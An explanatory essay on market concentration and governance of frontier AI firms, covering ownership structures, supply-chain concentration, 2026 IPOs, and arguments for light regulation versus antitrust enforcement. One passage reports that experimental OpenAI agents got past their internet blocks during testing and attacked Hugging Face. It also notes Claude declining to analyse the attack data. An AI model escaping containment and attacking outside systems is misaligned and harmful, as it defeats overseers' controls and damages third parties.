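# Market concentration and governance of frontier AI firms: competing views on government intervention

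## The firms, the industry around them and the forms of government intervention

Frontier AI firms are companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A model is the trained program behind a chatbot or a coding assistant. Few organisations try to train one of the best models, because the computing power required is so expensive. People disagree about how much power this gives those few firms over prices, other businesses and public life, and about what governments should do in response. Proposals range from leaving the firms largely alone to taking them into public ownership. Most of the debate is American because most of the leading firms are, but Chinese laboratories compete with them, and several of the industry's indispensable suppliers are in Europe and East Asia.

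### The firms and their owners

Five American companies and a group of Chinese ones build most of the leading models.

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. A non-profit foundation controls it, and Microsoft holds a large minority stake.
- Anthropic makes Claude. It too is a public benefit corporation, and its shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since November 2026. Amazon and Google own large stakes, while its seven founders hold just over half of the ordinary votes.
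- Google makes Gemini. It belongs to Alphabet, a listed company whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, keep a majority of the votes.
- SpaceXAI makes Grok. It is the AI business of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which absorbed Musk's start-up xAI on 2 February 2026, according to Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing*.
- Meta, the listed owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, builds its own models. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of its votes.
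- In China, Alibaba (the Qwen models) is a listed shopping and cloud company. Moonshot (Kimi) belongs to its founders and private investors, DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and ByteDance, which created TikTok, is also in private hands. Several of these firms publish open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run.

### From chip machines to chatbots

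The supply chain for AI products starts with the machines that make chips, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet scanners that print the finest circuits. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators, the processors on which firms train and run models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, install the chips in data centres and rent out the computing power. Frontier AI firms train their models on that capacity or in their own data centres. The chain ends with the applications people use, such as chatbots, coding tools and banks' automated help lines.

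Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared these layers using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. Four equal firms give 4 × 25², or 2,500, and a single seller gives the maximum of 10,000. American agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Cloud computing scores 1,410, high-bandwidth memory 4,174, and advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, 8,100, because TSMC does about 90 per cent of it. The ASML scanners score 10,000. Frontier models score lowest, though their score is based on a usage measure that has real limits.

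Electricity and minerals come even earlier in the supply chain. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States. The main worry with such an input is losing the supply, which would stop production. A price rise matters less when the input is a small share of a product's cost, because the percentage increase in that cost is roughly the input's price rise multiplied by its share. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would add about 0.1 per cent. Akimitsu concludes that these early layers are a matter for export controls and industrial policy, because they are under foreign or state control and antitrust cannot reach them. That is slightly too strong, since competition authorities sometimes act against foreign companies whose conduct affects the authorities'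 own markets, although no American court could easily break up ASML.

Some companies work in several layers. Google designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud, trains Gemini and puts it into a search engine used by billions. Amazon also has its own chips, cloud and models. SpaceX has data centres, Grok and the social network X. Alibaba is the closest Chinese equivalent.

Contracts and shareholdings closely link even the firms that have no common owner, as Anthropic's case shows. In a funding announcement published by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, Anthropic listed agreements for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon, another five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom, and access to SpaceX's Colossus data centres. The SpaceX contract is worth $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). That is $15 billion a year to a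 company that owns a competing model and had total revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025. Dina's *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Google, Nvidia and TSMC agreed to buy shares in Anthropic's stock-market offering. About 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' online marketplaces, according to its share filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Anthropic wrote in the filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

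### Some economics and law

Market power is a firm's ability to raise prices, worsen terms or exclude rivals without losing its customers. The only petrol station on a long desert road has far more of it than one of five at a busy junction. Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales, usage or capacity. High concentration is a reason to look for market power but does not prove it. A town with two supermarkets has a concentration index (HHI) of at least 5,000, yet prices may stay low if shoppers can easily walk from one to the other. Akimitsu, drawing on the economist Carl Shapiro, cautions that concentration can also rise because efficient firms win customers.

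Market power in one layer can spread to the next. A landlord who owns every shopfront on a street and also runs a café there can refuse to let to other cafés. Economists call this foreclosure, which means denying rivals an input or customers they need. A cloud company that sells its own models while renting computing power to other developers could likewise deny them that computing power.

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Water pipes are the usual example, because a second set under the same street would double the cost without supplying more water. AI models are partly similar, because the developer pays a huge sum once for training, and serving each extra customer costs far less. But serving customers still uses expensive chips, and a model, unlike a water main, can become outdated in months. How far the comparison holds matters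 for policy, because if one firm can supply the market most cheaply, splitting it up wastes money. The traditional remedies in that case are to regulate its prices or to own it publicly.

Antitrust law (called competition law outside the United States) forbids monopolisation, harmful mergers and agreements that restrain competition, such as two bakers agreeing on the price of bread. American law punishes a firm for the methods it uses to win or keep a monopoly, not for having one, so a baker who becomes the only one in town by baking better bread has done nothing illegal. The ban on agreements covers more than prices, so rival AI firms that want to agree to limit dangerous work may ask for an antitrust waiver, which is official permission for an agreement the law might otherwise forbid.

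Regulatory capture happens when a regulator or rule comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. If taxi owners fill the seats of a city board that licenses taxis, the board will find reasons to issue few new licences, and its members may sincerely believe they are protecting passengers. In AI, the worry is that safety tests could be so expensive that only the largest firms can pass them. Capture is an argument against badly made rules, but people who cite it against all rules have to account for the influence that large firms would have without any.

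### The range of intervention

From the least intrusive to the most, the main options are these.

1. Disclosure rules oblige firms to tell the government what they are building. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to require developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.
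2. Antitrust cases let authorities block a merger, forbid an exclusive contract or, rarely, break a company up. The firms stay private and the government stays out of their daily decisions.
3. Conditions on release require a firm to pass tests, restrict who may use a model or obtain permission before selling it.
4. Directed use means that the government decides whom a firm must serve, or for what. Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over exactly this, because Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.
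5. A public equity stake gives a government or a public fund shares in a private firm. The Trump administration already holds one in the chipmaker Intel.
6. A public option is a government-provided AI service offered alongside private ones, much as a municipal swimming pool operates beside private gyms.
7. Nationalisation transfers a private firm or its assets into state ownership.

The order is rough. A public option takes nothing from private firms, and their owners might well prefer it to strict licensing, which is lower on the list. Governments can also combine steps or adopt them only in part. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, for instance, rejected compulsory licensing but set up a voluntary 30-day process through which firms can give federal agencies access to a model before its release.

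The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats formal seizure as the most extreme of these interventions and argues that the United States will reach it, if at all, in stages. The government first learns what the firms are doing, then gains a say over certain releases, then becomes involved in their operations through classified work and priority access to chips and power. This forecast may be wrong, but the article makes a more useful point that a government can gain authority over a model long before it owns the company, a process some people call soft nationalisation. In China, for example, officials already steer private laboratories through model registration, procurement, allocation of computing power and informal guidance, so they have less need to seize them.

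### Ownership and control

Owning shares in a company normally brings both a claim on its profits and a vote on how managers run it. AI firms have separated the two to an unusual degree, and the best illustration is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering. EconoTimes calculated from the company's projections that Amazon and Google together would own about 28.4 per cent of its capital stock after the offering, but their shares generally carry no votes. A company belonging to the founders holds a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, has the power to choose most of the board through another class of shares.

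SpaceX separates voting power from share ownership in a different way. Musk held 85.1 per cent of the voting power in May 2026, according to Axios. SpaceX explained in its *Form S-1/A*, an amended prospectus, that Musk elects a majority of the board as long as he holds most of the votes within one class of shares, Class B. In October that class made up 39 per cent of the shares outstanding (5.3 billion of 13.6 billion), according to SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report. Musk can therefore choose most of the directors without owning most of the shares.

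If the US government bought a tenth of Anthropic's ordinary voting shares, it would receive a tenth of whatever those shares pay and have about 5 per cent of the votes on general matters, but it would have no part in choosing the majority of the board. A law that let an agency stop a release would give the government far more control without requiring it to own any shares. Some people want public shares so that citizens receive some of the profits and others want them so that the government can restrain the firms, but these aims call for different instruments.

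### Why the dispute sharpened in 2026

These ideas all predate 2026, but they became urgent that year, partly because the firms filed to go public within a few months of one another. SpaceX filed confidentially on 1 April, sending a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, for review before its public release. Anthropic did the same on 1 June, when investors valued it at $965 billion (Garfinkle 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*). OpenAI announced its confidential filing on 8 June, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. President Trump voiced interest in public stakes in the leading firms that month.

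The figures have risen since. SpaceX, worth $1.25 trillion in February according to Wealth Professional, raised $75 billion when it listed in June. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described OpenAI's latest round in early November, when the company was still private. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told staff in August that it would list in 2027 or sooner. Anthropic listed on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reported that it sold shares at $83 and raised about $81 billion, the largest offering on record, and that its market value passed $2 trillion at one point that day. The shares closed at just over $97. If $78 a share corresponds to the $1.4 trillion in the published terms, that close implies a value of around $1.7 trillion.

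Investors who buy at such prices expect very large profits later. Anthropic took in $16.2 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025, but lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it through a one-off charge, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The valuation alone cannot show whether the expected profits would come from market power or simply from an enormous market. The listings have also drawn political attention. In October Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, warned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the offering could bring risk into the financial system. Her party will control both chambers of Congress from January.

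The other cause was the models themselves. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities, and gave it only to selected organisations. OpenAI also applies stronger controls to models above certain capability thresholds. The Cairo Review argues that a company that restricts a model in this way has conceded the central premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. But a firm can accept that somebody must restrict a model and still maintain that its own staff should do it, which was roughly Anthropic's position in its quarrel with the Pentagon.

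Days after its June filing, Anthropic also suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its global peers agreed and the agreement could be enforced. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous.

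## The case for private ownership and light regulation

Some economists and policy writers want frontier AI firms to remain privately owned, with few rules beyond the laws that already apply to every business. They think competition restrains these firms better than officials could, and that closer government control would protect the leading firms from rivals. The fullest recent statement of this view is the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the policy analyst Adam Thierer published a week after Senator Bernie Sanders called for the government to own half of the largest AI companies.

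Thierer sees a market as a way to find out which models and products work. Nobody knows this in advance, so many firms have to try, and customers choose among the results. A government that owns shares or approves releases has to choose beforehand. Firms then gain more by pleasing officials than by pleasing customers, and officials responsible for an industry's performance start to protect its existing companies. The country loses the supply of new firms that gave it its technological lead, and politicians gain influence over the models' answers.

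### Ownership, licensing and new rules

Opponents of intervention agree most readily that the state should not own AI firms. In *Government-owned AI is a terrible idea*, former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg (2026) complained that both parties saw "immediate dollar signs" in state ownership. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) objected to it on behalf of the libertarian Cato Institute in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*. David Sacks, an investor who served as Trump's "AI czar" and now co-chairs his science council, warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*).

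Sacks also opposes licensing. MRC Free Speech America (2026) quoted him attacking a "permissioning regime" in which firms would need Washington's approval to release a model or sell chips. But he does want some rules, and in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* he favoured one federal rulebook over a patchwork of state laws. Thierer similarly told a House subcommittee that European regulation and state mandates together squeeze American developers. In *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*, the economics writer James Pethokoukis (2026) also criticises licensing in particular.

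Others reject almost any new rule. In *America does not need a shadow approval system for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026), AI executive Aaron Poynton opposes even a voluntary review before release, because he thinks lawyers, investors and government buyers would soon expect it. He would punish people who use AI to hack, steal or defraud, and leave lawful developers alone. Clyde Wayne Crews's *Welcome to the Machine* (2026), a Competitive Enterprise Institute paper, calls schemes to control AI "progressive tools to control society".

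Thierer rejects government ownership and licensing but would accept taxes and regulations that apply to businesses generally. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, takes the mildest position of the group. In *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, Frazier (2026) accepts intervention against "proven, empirical risks at the frontier" and wants new AI laws to expire unless legislators renew them.

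### Airlines, broadcasting, the internet and nuclear power

Thierer's best historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which American airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. President Carter put the economist Alfred Kahn in charge of it in the late 1970s. Kahn concluded that the airlines had captured the board so thoroughly that only abolition would help passengers, and he worked with fellow Democrats to abolish it. Fares fell, and passengers still flew in inspected planes because Congress kept the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft and pilots. The episode is good evidence against letting officials pick competitors and set prices, but hardly evidence against safety testing.

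In the Minot Daily News' *Government should stay away from AI race* (2025), the economist Stephen Moore cites the internet as an example of success, recalling how AOL, Netscape and MySpace gave way to Google, Amazon and Facebook while the federal government did little to intervene. But a web company in the 1990s could start with a few programmers and rented servers, whereas Amazon alone, according to Common Dreams, has announced plans to invest $200 billion in AI and robotics. The turnover that Moore admires has also slowed. Google and Amazon have held their positions for two decades and now supply computing power to many of their potential challengers.

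Nuclear power is closer to AI in its costs. The Washington Examiner column *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday's nuclear power opposition* blames regulation for a ninefold rise in the cost of atomic energy and for thirty years in which America approved no new plant. Regulation deserves only part of the blame, because slower growth in electricity demand and cheap gas also discouraged utilities from building. Still, the example shows that rules can stifle an industry with very large upfront costs. Governments wrote those rules because a reactor accident can harm people many miles away who never bought the reactor's electricity.

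Thierer's most recent examples seem to me his strongest, because they concern government discretion over what a firm does or publishes. The Trump administration used its "golden share" in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and over late-night hosts' jokes about the president. Carr relied on the power to license rather than on shares, so Thierer's warning applies to some forms of AI licensing as well as to state ownership.

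### Competition and what officials know

Thierer describes a market in which firms that overcharge lose customers and high profits attract new entrants. He notes that the public had never heard of some leading AI firms a few years ago. In the Heritage Foundation commentary *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, Swanson (2026) also argues that competition among open and closed models is often the best regulation. How well entry and prices support this view is an empirical question, but another argument from the same camp is in tension with it. In the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026), the economist Jeremy Nighohossian opposed a public option partly because chips are scarce and the state would have to compete for engineers with the best-financed companies in history. A start-up would also have to compete with those companies, but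 without the state's power to raise taxes.

Nighohossian also doubts that officials know enough. The government's health-insurance website failed at its launch despite years of preparation, and the tax service recently needed billions of dollars to update its systems. These are good reasons to doubt that a federal department could run a leading laboratory. Testing a model requires less expertise than running a laboratory, much as a food inspector need not be able to run a restaurant. In July, Fortune reported that a British agency believed OpenAI's latest model probably had cyber vulnerabilities similar to one that had led Washington to restrict exports of Anthropic's Fable. The firms know more about their models than any agency, but Frazier points out that they have no clear business interest in disclosing some of what they know about training. A disclosure rule would put that knowledge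 to use without requiring officials to design anything.

### The cost of complying

Many rules cost about the same to follow regardless of a firm's size. Suppose that a safety evaluation, including legal fees and paperwork, costs $10 million. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, but 20 per cent for a start-up with sales of $50 million. Such a rule can reduce the number of competitors while barely affecting the largest firms.

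Sacks accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to obtain rules that only it can easily meet, as the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (The DMV is the office that issues driving licences in many US states.) Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to favour smaller competitors, often by supporting exemptions for firms whose revenue or spending on training falls below a set level. Frazier cites two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, that set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, but he adds that start-ups dispute that this spares them. They may be right if large customers ask exempt suppliers for the same paperwork.

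Compliance costs are small relative to what frontier AI companies spend. Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceX alone costs $15 billion a year, and a $10 million evaluation would add less than a thousandth to that. Compliance costs are therefore a strong argument against rules for every AI developer but a weak one against rules that cover only the most capable models.

Delay could do more damage than paperwork. Poynton objects to a 90-day review, and a challenger waiting for approval of a better model loses sales to an incumbent whose older model is already available. Jeremy Kahn replies to Sacks that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, which probably suit big chains best. That comparison makes regulation look better than it should, because opening a restaurant is cheap enough for thousands of people to try.

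### The race with China

In June Sacks estimated that America led China by six to nine months and warned that it could lose that lead under an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves medicines. In January the Washington Examiner editorial *Bernie Sanders can't and won't stop AI development, and that's good* opposed Sanders's proposed moratorium on new data centres on similar grounds. The editors argued that China would not slow down in return and that the country that leads in AI will shape the international rules.

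Ninety days is a third to a half of the lead that Sacks described, but the laboratory can keep training its next model while a release is under review. If every release slips by 90 days, the delay stays at 90 days and does not grow with each new model. Delayed sales may still cause some lasting loss, because sales pay for later training. A moratorium on data centres would harm the lead much more because it would limit computing power, and the editors' argument is stronger there.

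Jeremy Kahn observes that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling data and identifying AI-generated content. This only partly answers Sacks, because such rules need not slow the training of frontier models. In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) question whether testing has to come at the expense of speed, and argue that leadership will also depend on understanding and securing the models.

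### Harm to people outside the market

Competition protects customers because they can leave, but it does much less for people who never bought the product. Mittal recounts in *Bernie Sanders's AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* that in July 2026, experimental agents OpenAI was testing got past their internet blocks and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality. Competition can make it worse, because a laboratory that spends longer on containment may fall behind one that does not.

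Mittal finds support for open competition even here. When Claude refused to examine the attack data, the researchers used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Having several suppliers clearly helped, though only after the break-in. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened its controls. The agents attacked during the company's own test, so Poynton's remedy of punishing criminals fits the case poorly, and a licence for public release would not have covered it.

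Liability is a better answer for this camp. If courts make a developer pay for the damage its models do, it has a reason to prevent the next attack, and no agency has to approve anything. This works when victims can trace the harm and the firm can pay. According to Newsday's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), Amodei fears a swarm of agents that takes over the internet and does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Few companies could pay that much, and Frazier's test of proven risk could be met too late if the first proof were a disaster.

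Car regulation is a useful precedent. The Washington Times (2024) recalled a Californian legislator's campaign in the 1960s to ban the internal-combustion engine. It credited much of the later fall in pollution to innovation and consumer demand, but acknowledged that emissions standards contributed. The standards probably contributed a lot, because most of the benefit of a cleaner car goes to people other than the driver who pays for it. Manufacturers stayed in private ownership and decided for themselves how to meet the standards.

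### The Trump administration in 2026

The administration entered 2026 firmly in favor of light regulation. In December 2025 it had issued an order against state AI laws (The Markup, *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order*, 2025), which called for companies to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (Fortune, 2026). In May, Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied Trump not to sign an order on testing advanced models, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Trump signed the voluntary version in June. In July he said that "you need some guardrails, but you want to do as little as possible" (Goddard, *Trump Wants as Few AI Guardrails as Possible*, 2026). By August he was resisting controls proposed in Congress (PYMNTS, *Trump Pushes Back on AI Rules as Congress Weighs Tighter Controls*, 2026).

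In September Amodei called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported him. Trump acknowledged on 13 September that AI needed some regulation but gave no specifics and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he worried about losing ground to China. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted his call to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with Xi Jinping's position.

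Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported that senior officials had been meeting privately almost every day to plan possible guardrails. Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that on 29 September Trump announced an accord with AI executives that provides for internal and external reviews.

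The administration has intervened far more than its language suggests. By Thierer's count, it has taken stakes in a dozen companies. In the R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration's proposed stake in OpenAI*, he called its move to take 5 per cent of OpenAI "troubling". In June the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. The Democratic congressman Sam Liccardo (2026) noted that the National Security Agency installed Anthropic's model on classified networks while the Pentagon was removing it from its own computers. Kahn (2026), in *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government*, linked the company's troubles to its refusal to court the administration as other technology firms do.

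By Thierer's own reasoning, unwritten discretion may be worse than a published licensing rule, because under a rule all firms at least know what they must do, whereas discretion favours whichever firm is on good terms with the White House. The Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* proposes a version of light regulation in which the most urgent new law would restrain the government, with Congress rejecting federal stakes and clarifying the limits of agencies' existing powers.

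## The case for using antitrust law against concentration

Like Thierer, supporters of antitrust enforcement favour competition between private firms, but they doubt that it will last while a few companies own the inputs that every AI developer needs. The laboratories compete with one another but depend on cloud companies that are also their investors and rivals. Supporters believe that power lies in these links between layers of the industry, so they want enforcers to examine partnerships, exclusive supply and self-preference, in which a supplier favours its own product over those of customers who compete with it.

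The view has supporters in both parties. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under Biden, warned that partnerships with large technology firms can "deprive startups of key AI inputs", according to PYMNTS's *FTC Issues Staff Report on AI Partnerships*. Gail Slater, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under Trump, thinks AI could raise nearly every classic antitrust problem at once. Her example is a dominant cloud company that gives its own AI products better prices or earlier access to chips. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, also cites the economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey, who think market power over AI does harm in two ways, because displaced workers earn less while everyone pays more for the AI. Unlike Stephen Moore, these people think the government's restraint over the internet allowed a few companies to monopolise the most important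 markets.

### What the FTC found in three partnerships

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is the best evidence on these links. The staff study covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In January 2024 the commission ordered the five companies to hand over their agreements, the reasoning behind them and their own analyses of competition, using a power to study an industry without accusing anyone of an offence. Because the staff had to protect trade secrets, they could often write only that "at least one" partnership contained a certain term.

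Based on public reports, the staff counted $13.75 billion invested by Microsoft in OpenAI, and $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic. The investors gained a stake in the developers' success, and press reports also described revenue-sharing terms in all three partnerships. The reported terms covered even the developers' direct sales to their own customers, so a cloud company would earn money when a customer bypassed its cloud.

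Much of the money also went back to the cloud companies that invested it. In September 2023, Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, which matched Amazon's first investment. The staff called this "circular spending". One cloud company noted internally that it ran little risk, since it could use or resell the computing capacity if its partner ran out of money.

The cloud companies' influence over developers varied more. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024. It was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model independently before putting it on its partner's cloud, or offer its direct customers a substantially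 better one.

The cloud companies also learned from their AI partners. One could see its partner's customer numbers, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Another called its partnership a "crystal ball" that showed what equipment AI would need in future. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, his company had the rights, people, data and computing power to carry on alone.

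The developers also gained from the partnerships, which brought them engineers, new customers, chips designed around their needs and, in some cases, discounts much larger than the advertised ones. At least one of the five companies believed that only a few developers could surpass the best models of the time, and that such partnerships were an important way to get the computing power to do so. Without the partnerships, Google might have faced weaker competitors.

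The staff saw three possible harms. A cloud company might keep scarce computing power from its partner's rivals, or use confidential information to build competing products. Spending commitments and specialised equipment might also make it too expensive for a developer to leave its cloud provider. The documents gave some support to the first concern. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods, although this proves only that chips were scarce, not that the company planned to exclude anyone.

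The staff did not judge whether anyone had broken the law, and wrote that a proper analysis would need evidence from other companies. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted to publish the study but objected to its section on harms. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, advised readers to skip that section or read it "with tremendous skepticism", because three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. He agreed with Khan that the commission must stop established technology firms from protecting themselves from a threat by controlling AI developers.

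Since then the partnerships have become less exclusive. Anthropic has added SpaceX to its suppliers, and Microsoft has built Claude into its Copilot assistant and agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Each laboratory now has more suppliers, which weakens the worry about lock-in, but more of those suppliers own stakes in more than one laboratory. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated both Anthropic partnerships in 2024 and closed the inquiries.

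### When a supplier gains by serving its rivals badly

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) presents a four-step formal model of the concern about foreclosure. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests.

1. One company supplies a model to many independent application developers, who pay for access. It also sells an application of its own.
2. The company decides how good a service each application gets, including its speed, its reliability and the features available to it.
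3. The developers see these terms and decide whether to enter. Those who do choose their prices and how much work to put into their products.
4. Customers pick an application by quality and price. Quality is a weighted average of the supplier's service, with weight α, and the developer's own work, with weight 1 − α.

Bad service sends some of the rivals' customers to the supplier's own application. It also drives some rivals away, and they stop paying for access. The supplier ends up serving itself better than its rivals when

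α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] > p × ρ × η ÷ q.

On the left, m is the profit margin on the supplier's own application, S is its market share and s is each rival's share. On the right, p is the price of access, ρ is the probability that a rival enters, η is the percentage by which entry rises when service improves by one per cent, and q is the quality of service that rivals receive, from 0 to 1. A supplier therefore gains most from favouring its own application when applications depend heavily on the model, its own application is very profitable, access brings in little money and rivals have no alternative supplier.

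In early 2026 about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses and developers, so it had little reason to degrade their service to favour its consumer chatbot. Its incentives are less clear in programming tools, where Claude Code competes with products such as Cursor that run on the same Anthropic models. By April 2026 Besanson had found no public evidence that Anthropic favoured its own tool.

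Besanson sets α at 0.80 and the margin at 0.40 for Google. For every supplier, the paper sets p at 0.15 and both ρ and η at 0.5. It gives no market shares, so this example assumes that Google's application has half the market and each of 20 rivals has 2 per cent. The left side of the condition is 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.5 × 0.52, or 0.083. If the rivals receive perfect service (q = 1), the right side is 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0375. The condition holds, and the formula gives a gap in quality of about 0.05.

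This result is fragile. Of the 0.083 on the left, 0.080 comes from making Google's own service better, which competition law normally favours, and only 0.003 comes from making the rivals' worse. The supplier also chooses q itself. Solving the paper's equations for both levels of service together gives about 0.08 for Google's application and 0.19 for its rivals. At that low q, further cuts would drive away so much paying business that the right side rises to 0.195 and the condition fails. Besanson reports a gap of 0.27 for Google, but the published inputs cannot produce that figure, because with 20 equal rivals the left side cannot exceed 0.084 whatever the market shares.

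Besanson acknowledges other limits. The model has a single dominant supplier, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell to businesses, and software that switches between their AI models makes it easier for customers to change supplier. Several inputs are judgements rather than measurements, and Besanson describes the comparison of firms as a stylised mapping of risk. The model is a good guide to what an investigator should look for, but it is poor evidence that any particular company is doing it.

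### Open investigations at the end of 2026

The main American case concerns the chipmaker Nvidia, which announced in September that it would buy the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026) reports that the price is $12.93 billion, including money to retain staff, and that the platform holds more than three million models. The Justice Department is examining whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). By 29 October, the department had not issued a "second request", the formal demand for documents that prolongs a merger review.

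Nvidia promises to keep the platform open to other companies' chips and clouds, and presents it as a counterweight to closed systems such as OpenAI's. Nvidia may well mean this, since every open model needs chips. But its programming software, CUDA, works only with its own chips, and small choices about which tools the platform supports best could steer developers towards Nvidia's chips. The purchase could strengthen competition between models while weakening it between chips.

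The department is also examining Nvidia's purchases of two software companies, Run:ai and SchedMD, and its licensing deal with the chip start-up Groq. The more serious allegation, described in 鲍's *美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, is that Nvidia may have offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. This practice, known as tying, would let Nvidia extend its power from one market into another without buying another company. The investigation began under Biden and has not led to a lawsuit.

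The FTC is reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses the basic designs of many processors and has begun to compete in data-centre chips. This structure resembles the one in Besanson's model, with chip designs in place of AI models.

European regulators are scrutinising Nvidia's promises about Hugging Face, and ten civil-society organisations have asked them to investigate the deal, but the regulators may lack jurisdiction. Brussels can normally review a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in EU sales, and Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is about $150 million. The EU reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which was also below the threshold, and Nvidia appealed. Bologa notes that the European Court of Justice is due to rule on the appeal this month. If Nvidia wins, Brussels will find it harder to examine purchases of small but important AI companies.

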